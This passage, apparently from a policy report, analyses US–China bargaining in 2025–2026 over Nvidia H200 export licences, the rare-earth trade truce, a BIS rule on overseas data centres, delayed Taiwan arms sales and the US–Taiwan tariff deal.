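| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then in June 2026 |

The Pentagon withdrew the February list soon after issuing it, so only Tencent was formally listed when BIS approved the chips. That is at best a partial defence of BIS, because Tencent had been listed for about a year and still received everything it asked for. The February list, even though it was withdrawn, had also shown what the Pentagon thought of the other three.

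Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips went to companies designated as Chinese military firms, according to Outlook India. Four such companies account for 272,000 of the 879,868 chips approved, so his percentage is correct for approvals, but it does not describe deliveries. None of the approved H200s had reached China by May, and nobody has published a breakdown by company of what arrived later. Tencent, the only one of the four on the list of military firms at the time, accounts for 17% of the approvals.

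McGuire also questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. This criticism holds whether or not any chips were delivered, because BIS made its judgement when it granted the licences and could not count on Beijing to keep the chips out. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) raises the concern that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. Nvidia answered that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

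### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied Trump for months to allow H200 sales to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company formerly led by the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang, is under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. It denies wrongdoing.

Five days after the resignation, Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's restrictions would be enough to explain the halt commercially, given the stock already waiting in Hong Kong. The scandal may also have made Nvidia more cautious, but there is no direct evidence of that.

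The US government had not ordered the halt. In a CNBC interview after the Shenzhen summit that week, the interviewer told Bessent that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s. Bessent replied that he did not expect any change in policy and that sales would continue "as planned", according to Mint's *Trump backs Huang's return as Nvidia CEO*.

Trump then worked to get Huang his job back. Vice President JD Vance spoke to Huang, and the administration assured Nvidia's directors that he posed no national security risk. The board reinstated him on 23 November, 11 days after he left. "I made the deal," Trump told CNBC, adding that he and Xi had discussed Huang "at length", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'I made the deal'*. Trump had earlier denied discussing Huang with Xi, so the role of that conversation is uncertain.

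No reports of renewed H200 shipments had followed Huang's return by 5 December. The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* reports that Washington put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist on the day he was reinstated. The Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese use of chips abroad shortly before.

### Whether China was part of the bargain

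The evidence of a link to US–China trade policy is weaker for the H200 than for the H20. In July 2025, three senior officials tied the H20 to trade negotiations. For the H200, Trump said only that he had told Xi about the sales and that Xi was pleased. Bessent came closer to describing a deal in November 2026, when he said "we've already agreed" that the H200 was the most powerful chip Washington would sell to China. He may have meant an agreement with Beijing or a decision within the administration. He did not say what China had given in return.

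The timing fits a deal with Beijing and lobbying by Huang equally well. The announcement came within about six weeks of the October truce, and AsiaOne describes the arrangement as "negotiated by Washington and Beijing". But the announcement also came five days after Huang met Trump.

Washington's known conditions for delivering the H200 concerned the chips, the buyers and Nvidia's payment, and none required anything of the Chinese government. BIS kept approving licences while Beijing blocked the purchases, and Bessent still stood by the policy after Nvidia had given up on it. If the administration had been using the H200 to obtain something from China, it would have had reason to suspend the licences until China provided it.

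China is not known to have conceded anything specifically in return for the H200. The well-documented bargain is between Trump and Huang, who called access to China "a big gift for us". Trump may also have hoped to earn some goodwill from Xi. If so, the H200 was a poor choice, because Beijing spent most of the following year keeping the chips out.

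## The trade truce: rare earths against export controls

There is little evidence of what China gave in return for either chip deal, but there is more for the trade truce, because both governments published what they had agreed. Trump and Xi settled the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after their negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur.

The dispute behind the truce had escalated within weeks. On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS wanted to stop restricted firms from buying through legally separate subsidiaries. The rule covered about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025). Ten days later China announced sweeping new controls on rare earth exports to all countries. The United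 States threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### What each side paused

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, presented the two sets of export controls as a single exchange in which Washington would suspend the Affiliates Rule and Beijing would suspend its controls of 9 October, each for one year. Both governments also suspended the port fees they had imposed on each other's shipping. The United States removed 10 percentage points of tariffs that it had imposed over fentanyl and kept a further 24 points suspended, leaving a "reciprocal" tariff of 10%. China adjusted its own tariffs to match.

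In November 2025 China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed the ban in December 2024, the same month the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. This suspension had its own expiry date, 27 November 2026.

The two governments described China's commitments differently. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China would issue general licences for American users of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which meant "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". MOFCOM mentioned only the controls of 9 October, not the licensing of seven rare earths that China had introduced in April 2025. China can still delay shipments by exporters who need a licence. The White House also gave tonnages for soybean purchases, while MOFCOM referred only to "expanding agricultural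 product trade".

In writing, the United States agreed to suspend one named export control rule. Neither account includes a general American promise to add no more export controls. Neither mentions Blackwell or any other AI chip, so the H200 decision that followed in December was not part of the published deal.

The two governments may also have had a broader understanding. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes a "tacit understanding" that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. Some American decisions fit this. In December 2025 US trade officials found that China's semiconductor policies were unfair, but left the resulting tariff at zero until June 2027, according to CBS News' *Trump administration says China's chip policies are unfair but will delay tariffs*. Any such understanding was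 unwritten, and in November 2026 the two governments disagreed about what it covered.

### How mineral controls work as leverage

China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. It is also the largest producer of germanium. The larger the share, the more power it gives Beijing. An American company that loses its Chinese antimony can look for another mine, probably at a higher price, but one that loses its Chinese gallium has almost nowhere else to buy it.

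Much of the pressure from rare earths comes through magnets. A carmaker cannot finish an electric motor without its magnets, however little they cost, so a small interruption in supply can hold up a much more valuable product. The German market report *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026) notes that shortages in 2025 showed this could delay production. Beijing can cause a shortage without announcing a ban by processing licences slowly, approving less than a buyer asked for, or favouring some countries over others, all of which is hard to prove from outside.

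According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. This leverage probably weakens each time China uses it, because buyers who have been cut off once will pay for other sources. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have "everything that we need" in 10 months. From January 2027, American defence contractors may no longer buy magnets made in China. The truce had done little for these contractors. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China's ban on exports to US military users and its general licensing requirements remained in effect throughout.

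### What each side delivered

Both governments largely kept the promises that they could fulfil by issuing a notice. The promises that required goods to move did much worse.

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US: suspend the Affiliates Rule | BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025. Washington later agreed to extend the pause to 10 January 2027. |
| China: suspend the controls of 9 October 2025 | China suspended them and extended the pause to 10 January 2027. |
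| China: ease supplies of rare earths to American users | Washington says China has not done so. |
| China: buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans in late 2025, then 25 million a year to 2028 | Washington was still demanding "concrete actions" on farm purchases in November 2026. |
| China: buy 200 Boeing aircraft (Trump's figure from the May 2026 summit) | A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed in November to buy 50. |

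China accepted that Washington had done its part on the Affiliates Rule. The commerce ministry called the suspension an "important step", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). Washington had also agreed to hold back tariffs, but the Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 covered those tariffs, so for a time the administration could no longer threaten to impose them.

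American dissatisfaction shaped the truce's first extension. On 24 September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent announced that the truce would run for two more months, to 10 January. He called this a "compliance period" to test whether China would honour its farm purchases, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026). On 6 November Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, raised the purchases again in a video call with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Greer's demand for "concrete actions" also covered rare earths and other critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate*. His complaint implies that China had bought too few soybeans, but it does not indicate the size of the shortfall.

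There is a little more evidence on magnets. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes between January and August 2026, but only 9.6% went to the United States, according to trade figures cited in *US-China-Handelsfrieden*. That share, about 4,000 tonnes, was the lowest in the series. The record total shows that China had magnets to sell, but the low American share alone does not show that Beijing withheld them. Some American buyers may have found other suppliers or bought magnets inside finished motors. The low share does support Washington's complaint that too few magnets were arriving.

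The September summit added new promises before earlier ones had been fulfilled. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The two sides agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods and to set up a working group on agriculture, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). China left soybeans out of its tariff cuts, which Cyprus Mail interprets as saving them for later bargaining. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the first official accounts still gave no starting date for the tariff cuts.

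### The rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen talks, BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of restricted American computing power abroad. Since October 2023, US rules had barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China. BIS had not said whether that covered a data centre in, say, Malaysia that kept the chips and sold a Chinese customer time on them. Many companies assumed it did not, and by one forecast such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

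Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is roughly 760 H200 chips, at about 15,800 units each. BIS adds up capacity across linked sites, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and customers who use an intermediary. If the data centre refuses to identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier had the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

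The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. A data centre that later starts selling that much computing power to a Chinese company needs authorisation, according to National Law Review. Operators who already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of smuggling, but exempted American companies that file monthly reports.

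There are two large exceptions. Chinese companies may still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, and they may use overseas data centres to run recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for a user.

China's commerce ministry objected at once, saying on 17 November that the measures went against the two leaders' understandings and threatening countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

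Washington answered that it had only closed a loophole. BIS also maintained that renting out chips in this way had been illegal since 2023, a claim that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 90 days BIS gave operators to apply for licences, and the licence requirement for shipments to five more countries was clearly new. If the leaders did have an understanding that Washington would add no technology controls, this rule broke it, though it did not breach the published terms.

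### Why Beijing held back

On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027. The suspension had been due to end on 27 November, and Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting it expire. The extension also kept the ban on superhard materials and the stricter checks on graphite suspended.

One explanation is Xi's political calendar. The Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027, at which observers expect him to win a fourth term, and he is still purging senior officials. China's economy is also slowing, as Hindustan Times' *What Donald Trump’s meeting with Xi Jinping has—and hasn’t—achieved* (2026) points out. These are good reasons for him to avoid a trade war, but they would also have favoured an extension longer than two months.

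Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was showing "some patience" while Washington decided what to do, and that its response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. The dates support his account. If the 90 days ran from 19 November, when the rule was due to take effect, they would end in mid-February, after both the truce and the minerals suspension had expired. Beijing could not yet know how many licences BIS would refuse, and a short extension let it keep its threat in place until it knew more.

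Other analysts stress Xi's trust in Trump personally. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that "Trump is Xi's best option." She thought Beijing blamed the new controls on divisions within the administration and wanted to protect its relationship with the president. BIS had indeed said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Chen Hong, a Chinese scholar, attributed the rule to "departmental power struggles" in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

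Trump's campaign to restore Huang at Nvidia may have strengthened that view. The board reinstated him the day before China announced the extension. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension already but may have announced it early as a message to Trump. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch". He did not think Beijing was rewarding Huang's return.

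The explanations are compatible, but Zhou's explains the most. Trust in Trump can explain why Beijing spoke mildly in Shenzhen, but it explains less well why Beijing kept its options so short-term, and it was Trump's own National Security Council that directed the rule.

### New tariffs and new controls

The day after China's extension, Greer's office proposed a 20% tariff on most Chinese goods, arguing that China's industrial policies create excess manufacturing capacity. The 20% includes an existing tariff over forced labour, so the increase would be at most 10 percentage points, according to Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026). The proposal would restore the rate that applied before the Supreme Court's decision, as the law firm Hunton shows in *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*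 (2026). On many Chinese goods, it would be added to duties of about 25% from Trump's first term.

The proposal stays within the truce's tariff ceiling, but it includes a threat to raise the rate. The tariff would rise to 40% if the truce broke down, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). The law firm Kelley Drye describes a looser condition in *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026), under which the increase could follow if China did not adequately address American complaints about overcapacity. Washington could then double the tariff even while the truce held. No final decision can come before a public hearing on 25 January, so the administration will probably negotiate the truce's renewal with the tariff still pending.

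China called overcapacity a "false issue" and reserved the right to respond. On 30 November it announced that exporters would need licences from 29 December for certain legged robots, their joints and related software. The commerce ministry cited military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The Standard's *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* suggests that the licences could also be useful in negotiations, because China has a near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains. Like the American data centre rule, the robot controls break no published term of the truce.

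Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Shortly beforehand, three US agencies warned American companies that they could lose their assets in China under new Chinese regulations if they complied with US sanctions or export controls. China accused Washington of double standards, as Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports.

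### A trade in export controls

The truce meets the four tests for linkage better than either chip deal. Both governments stated the terms, and MOFCOM explicitly paired one side's controls with the other's. The timing fits closely, since Washington agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule about a month after issuing it. Delivery was conditional for at least the port fees, on which China said it would act once the American suspension took effect. BIS also set the Affiliates Rule to return automatically when the pause ended, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025), so the threat remained. China delivered something, since its October controls never took full effect, though American buyers got fewer magnets than Washington expected.

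Washington's concession at Busan was a security measure, the Affiliates Rule. BIS had justified the rule as a way to stop restricted companies from evading controls, and that reason still applied after China restricted rare earths. Padilla's complaint about the H20, that China had at last made export controls negotiable, therefore applies more strongly to Busan, where the concession covered thousands of companies and every controlled product they might buy.

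It also gives Beijing a reason to be patient about the data centre rule. BIS defends that rule as a way to close a loophole, which is also how it defended a rule that Washington has already suspended in return for minerals.

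## Taiwan arms sales and the wording on independence at the 2026 summits

Beijing has asked the Trump administration to stop selling weapons to Taiwan and to say that the United States opposes Taiwanese independence. By early December 2026, Beijing had obtained neither outright, but a record $14 billion arms package had been waiting for Trump's approval for most of the year.

### Military aid during the 2025 trade talks

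An early sign of bargaining came in September 2025, when the Washington Post reported that Trump had declined to approve $400 million in military aid to Taiwan while he negotiated with Beijing over trade and a possible summit (SpaceWar, *Trump declines approval of Taiwan military aid package*, 2025). The Biden administration had approved more than $2 billion in such aid.

This is weaker evidence of a trade than it looks. A White House official told the Post that the decision was not final. The Post also noted that Trump dislikes sending weapons without payment, as he had shown over Ukraine. Taiwan gets military aid free but pays for the arms it buys, and in August American and Taiwanese defence officials had met in Alaska to discuss sales that could run to billions of dollars. Trump may simply have preferred selling weapons to giving them away, which would fit what he did in December.

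### The $11 billion package of December 2025

On 17 December 2025, nine days after Trump announced the H200 decision, his administration notified Congress of eight arms sales to Taiwan. Together they were worth more than all the arms that the United States sold Taiwan under Biden, which came to $8.4 billion according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. announces massive package of arms sales to Taiwan* (2025). The US-Taiwan Business Council's *USTBC Comments on Eight Arms Sales to Taiwan* (2025) lists the items:

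| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 82 HIMARS mobile rocket launchers and related equipment | $4.05 billion |
| 60 self-propelled howitzers | $4.03 billion |
| ALTIUS drones | $1.1 billion |
| Tactical Mission Network (software, equipment and services) | $1.01 billion |
| Javelin anti-tank missiles | $375 million |
| TOW anti-tank missiles | $353 million |
| Helicopter spare parts | $96 million |
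| Repair support for Harpoon missiles | $91 million |

The HIMARS request includes 420 ATACMS missiles, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2025). Rupert Hammond-Chambers, president of the US-Taiwan Business Council, said the launchers and howitzers could destroy landing craft and any Chinese troops who got ashore, but that nothing in the package dealt with a blockade.

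An administration publicly commits itself to an arms sale when it notifies Congress. Taiwan still has to sign a letter of offer and acceptance, which sets out the payments and delivery dates, and delivery can take years. Beijing responded to the notification by saying the package "grossly violates the one-China principle", according to Breaking Defense's *US greenlights massive, $11 billion military arms package to Taiwan* (2025), and then held live-fire drills around the island.

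The December arms sales are evidence against a simple swap of chips for Taiwan. Washington gives Beijing both chip licences and restraint on arms sales, so it can't be trading one for the other. If Trump offered Beijing both in return for rare earths or soybeans, the sales broke his side of the deal nine days after the H200 announcement. If he licensed the H200 in return for less Chinese military pressure on Taiwan, the drills were the opposite of what he sought. He might have hoped that the chips would soften Beijing's reaction to the arms sales, but no official is known to have said so, and the drills suggest that it didn't work.

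### The $14 billion package

The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* reports that Congress informally cleared the next arms package for Taiwan in January 2026, leaving the White House to send the formal notification. In March, a person familiar with the matter said that "everything is done" and that the sale needed only the president's "thumbs up", according to The Standard's *New US weapons for Taiwan could be approved after Trump's China trip*.

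The package consists mostly of air defence missiles, including PAC-3 interceptors for Taiwan's Patriot batteries and the ground-launched NASAMS system. The December sales did not include any air defence missiles. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Trump Shouldn’t Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* that the package reportedly also contains Javelin and TOW missiles.

In a February phone call, Xi told Trump to handle arms sales to Taiwan "with prudence", according to the Chinese account. This was unusually specific language for Xi. On 16 February Trump told reporters, "I'm talking to him about it", and promised a decision "pretty soon", as Woodhouse reported in *Decision on sale of weapons to Taiwan to be made soon* (2026).

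Three months later, at the end of the Beijing summit, a Fox News interviewer asked Trump whether he would approve the package. Trump said, "I'm holding that in abeyance and it depends on China." He then called it "a very good negotiating chip", according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). He did not say what he wanted in exchange, though he had been pushing Beijing to buy more American goods and put pressure on Iran.

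The package had already been waiting for months before that summit, so in May Trump was giving a reason for an existing delay. Some later reports nonetheless date the pause from the summit.

People close to the process repeatedly predicted that the wait would soon end. In June Trump said "we're looking at that" and indicated that he still planned to speak to Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, according to Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). In August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican congressman, expected the package to reach Congress soon and said that relations with Beijing would not affect it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). In October an administration official promised a decision "quite quickly", according to UNN's *Taiwan is awaiting Trump's decision on a $14 billion arms sale*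 (2026). On 4 December Trump gave much the same answer as he had in February. When reporters at the Reagan Library in California asked about the timing, he said only that "we will make a decision", according to UDN's *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定*.

### Why the package is late

Trump has delayed the package but has not refused it. In May, O'Connor, Chaturvedi and colleagues wrote in *Weekly Arms Update* (2026) that delay and new conditions were the immediate danger, and they did not expect a formal end to arms sales. The German Marshall Fund counts the current hold as the fourth major disruption in 21 years, after pauses in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015. Worries about cooperation with Beijing were often a reason for the earlier pauses too.

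Earlier presidents also slowed arms sales for the sake of relations with China, which qualifies Doshi's argument that Trump broke with a consensus of nearly half a century. Trump is unusual because he said publicly, while negotiating with Beijing about other things, that the decision depended on Beijing.

The administration's own explanation is the war with Iran, which began in late February. On 21 May Hung Cao, the acting navy secretary, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States was "doing a pause" on Taiwan sales to make sure it had enough munitions for the war, though he also said it had "plenty". Responsible Statecraft noted that his account conflicted with the reason Trump had given the week before. According to Al-Monitor (2026), a source told Reuters two days after the hearing that the sales take years to process and had nothing to do with the war.

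The argument about stocks has some merit, because PAC-3 interceptors are in high demand and a Taiwanese order could eventually compete with American ones for the same factory output. But Doshi notes that Taiwan's weapons would not come from American stocks and would not arrive for years. Notifying Congress now would therefore not take any missiles away from American forces. The timing also weakens the argument, since Congress had cleared the package a month before the war started.

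Money is another possible reason for the delay. In late 2025 Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, thought both governments were probably waiting for Taiwan's legislature to settle a special defence budget before any new sales went to Congress. But the administration notified Congress of the $11 billion package that December, months before the legislature approved the money. In May 2026 the legislature passed about two-thirds of the $40 billion the government had asked for and reserved it for American arms. According to Doshi, this covers both packages, so funding can't explain why the delay continued after May.

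Trump's calendar explains more, because there was nearly always a summit coming up that an arms sale could spoil. He met Xi in May, September and November, and expected to see him again in December. After the Beijing summit, Kuo Yu-ren, of a Taiwanese think tank, suggested that Trump might wait until Xi had visited Washington in September, according to The Standard's *Taiwan presses case for US arms after Trump says he's undecided* (2026). After that visit, the Taiwanese professor Ma Chun-wei said the two remaining summits gave both sides a reason to set Taiwan aside for a while, though he still considered further arms sales "inevitable".

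Beijing seems to have encouraged Trump to wait. The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* reports that unnamed sources told the Japanese news agency Kyodo on 12 September that China would cancel Xi's visit if Washington approved any new arms sales before it. Kyodo thought Trump was eager for a diplomatic success before the November midterm elections. The Financial Times had reported in May that Beijing was also holding up a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, over the same package.

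Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the threat to cancel may have changed nothing, because Trump had by then left the package unapproved for eight months. But if the reports are right, Beijing was making access to its leaders depend on how the US handled the arms sales. Waiting to avoid upsetting a summit would then be a concession to China, even if it was never written into a deal.

### "Does not support" and "opposes"

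Beijing's other request is for the United States to say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, rather than that it "does not support" it. Gibbs argues that "does not support" leaves the people of Taiwan free to settle the island's status, while "opposes" takes a side. Doshi describes a companion US pledge to accept any peaceful settlement that has the consent of the Taiwanese people. A promise to oppose independence would be hard to reconcile with that pledge, because Washington would be rejecting one possible settlement in advance.

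If Washington promised to oppose independence, Beijing could also argue that selling weapons to Lai's government broke the promise, because Beijing defines support for independence very broadly. It calls President Lai a "Taiwan independence diehard", and it said the December package sent "a gravely wrong signal" to separatists. In June it told Taiwan that seeking independence with American backing or by force of arms was "a dead end".

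Taipei uses the word "independence" differently, as Lai's office says that the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, is already "a sovereign, independent, democratic country". If the US government opposed independence, it would have to explain whether it objected to a future declaration or to Taiwan's current description of itself.

Trump has moved towards Beijing's position in spoken remarks without adopting its wording. In the Fox interview he said of US policy that "nothing's changed", but added, "I'm not looking to have somebody go independent", according to Fox News' *Trump reaffirms US policy on Taiwan after Xi's warning*. The German Marshall Fund sees this as a slight move away from the established position, and O'Connor and colleagues thought it signalled more explicit opposition to independence. The remark went further than declining to support independence, because Trump said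 he did not want it to happen. But he was speaking off the cuff, and as of early December his government had not changed its official wording.

### What each side reported from the three summits

At the Beijing summit in May, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned Trump of "clashes and even conflicts" if they mishandled it. Doshi notes that the White House's summary of the talks and its fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. Most of what is known about the American side comes from Trump, who said that he and Xi "talked the whole night" about Taiwan and discussed the arms sales "in great detail", and that he had made no commitments.

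Trump's account goes further than his government's documents, and he had no obvious reason to invent a discussion that would cause him trouble in Congress. His claim that he made no commitments is harder to check. Many observers had feared that the official wording would change, but it stayed the same, which is consistent with his claim.

Xi asked for the change of wording more directly in Washington in September, when he urged Trump to "maintain the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", as quoted by the German Marshall Fund. The word "maintain" implies that Trump already opposed independence. If Trump had agreed, or had let the phrase into a joint document, Beijing could have presented the change as already settled. According to the German Marshall Fund, Trump did not go along with the request.

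The only account of that request is Chinese. *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (Finley, 2026) attributes it to Chinese state media, and *Trump denies offering to sell arms to China's Xi* (Vanguard, 2026) reports that Trump declined to say whether he and Xi had discussed Taiwan during the visit. Xi very probably did make the request, since it repeats a long-standing Chinese aim, but the Chinese account is poor evidence of how Trump responded.

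On 27 September a Fox News presenter asked David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, whether Washington was denying Taiwan arms to appease Xi. Perdue rejected the idea and said that Trump was "as strong on Taiwan as I've ever seen anybody". He also said that Trump and Xi talked about further arms sales "every time they get together". According to Perdue, Trump usually said that America sells weapons to countries all over the world, and once asked Xi whether he would like to buy some.

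Trump denied the claim the next day. According to Business Standard's *Trump rejects ambassador's claim he offered US weapons to China's Xi*, he said "I never heard of that one" and suggested that Perdue had been talking about Taiwan, then said that selling arms to China was "maybe" a good idea. The State Department said that US law prohibits such sales and that nobody planned any.

The rest of Perdue's account matters more here than the supposed offer, which got most of the attention. If the account is accurate, Trump answered Xi's complaints by defending arms sales to Taiwan as ordinary business, which suggests he had not already agreed to stop them. It would also mean that the sales had become a regular item in talks with Beijing.

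Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, but less is known about this meeting than about the other summits. Fakti's *Expert* reported that Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute thought Taiwan had "probably" come up and doubted that the leaders had agreed on anything. Cooper was not in the room, so this is an informed guess. Neither government is known to have announced any agreement on Taiwan at the meeting. Cooper expected no decision on the $14 billion package for at least another month, possibly not until after the G20 summit.

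### The official denials

American officials have insisted throughout that nothing has changed. *A Recipe for Disaster in Taiwan*, by Lissner and Rapp-Hooper, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate this a few days after the "negotiating chip" interview. Perdue repeated it in September.

Lai's office also said in May that US policy "remain[s] unchanged", and Lai said that Taiwan "will absolutely not be sacrificed or traded". The government said that Washington had not told it of any delay to arms sales (Blanchard and Lee, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*, 2026). In September the defence minister, Wellington Koo, said that American officials had assured him that US policy had not changed. He added that Taiwan had received no notice of changes to arms sales (ABC News, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*, 2026).

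Taiwan's government would have reason to say this even if it was worried. It needs Trump's goodwill to get the weapons, and it needs its own legislature to keep paying for them. Some members of the opposition Kuomintang had argued that Taiwan should set aside money only for arms that Washington had formally approved. If Lai's ministers admitted that the package was in trouble, they would prove these critics right.

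The denials also do not rule out the main concern, that the president could let Beijing influence when, or whether, he approves a particular sale while the policy of selling Taiwan arms remains in force. The formal US position is still consistent with the Six Assurances. Washington has set no date for ending arms sales, has not altered its position on sovereignty and is not known to have agreed to consult Beijing.

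Trump's conduct is much harder to reconcile with the assurance about consultation. DeSombre argued that merely discussing the sales breaks no promise. That argument would cover a president who listens to a complaint and then decides for himself, but Trump said that the outcome depended on China. He also did not claim to be bound by the assurances, remarking that 1982 was "a big far distance away". The administration maintains that the Six Assurances still stand, but Trump has talked as if they need not affect what he does with this package.

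### Is there a trade?

The link between the arms package and China is the most clearly stated of any in these negotiations, because the president stated it himself, on the record. His officials have given assurances that policy is unchanged, but in doing so none of them withdrew what he said.

The timing is less clear. The $11 billion package came just after a concession on chips and less than two months after the trade truce, so Trump was evidently not avoiding arms sales in general then. The $14 billion package has stalled through a year of summits. The delay fits bargaining, but it fits caution about the next meeting almost as well.

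Trump said that approval depended on China, but nobody specified in public what China had to do. Kyodo's sources described a much more exact condition, set by China for the United States, that the visit would not take place if there were new arms sales.

Xi did come to Washington, and no new arms sale had gone ahead when he came. If Kyodo's sources were right, this is the best candidate for a completed exchange, though a small one. China also promised purchases at the summits, but no source ties them to the arms package. China made no concessions on Taiwan itself, and in late September its military was still sending aircraft and ships towards the island almost daily.

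No source shows the United States or China exchanging AI chips for a concession on Taiwan. No official on either side has described China's imports of H200s as a return for the delay to the Taiwan arms package, although the timing could suggest such a deal. Beijing began to let in small numbers of the chips in July, two months after Trump said that the package depended on China. China's need for training chips is enough to explain the imports.

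## The US–Taiwan deal on tariffs and chip factories

Under Taiwan's own deal with Washington, Taiwanese companies will build chip factories in the United States, and Washington will limit its tariffs on Taiwanese goods. The two sides' unofficial missions, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, signed the terms.

On 15 January 2026, the missions signed a memorandum of understanding that covers investment and the tariffs on particular products, including chips. On 12 February, they signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which mainly covers trade barriers. Taiwan's Office of Trade Negotiations described them as separate documents on separate issues (Chung and Ho, 2026, *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12*). A court ruling soon upset the trade agreement but left most of the memorandum intact.

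### The terms

Under the memorandum, Taiwanese chip and technology companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. Taiwan will also provide credit guarantees, which cover lenders' losses if companies cannot repay their loans. The department described these guarantees as "at least" $250 billion in January but as "up to" $250 billion by May, which is also how Taipei describes them.

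In return, Washington agreed to cap its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%. The cap includes the normal import duty, so importers would pay 15% in total, not 19%, on a product with a normal duty of 4%.

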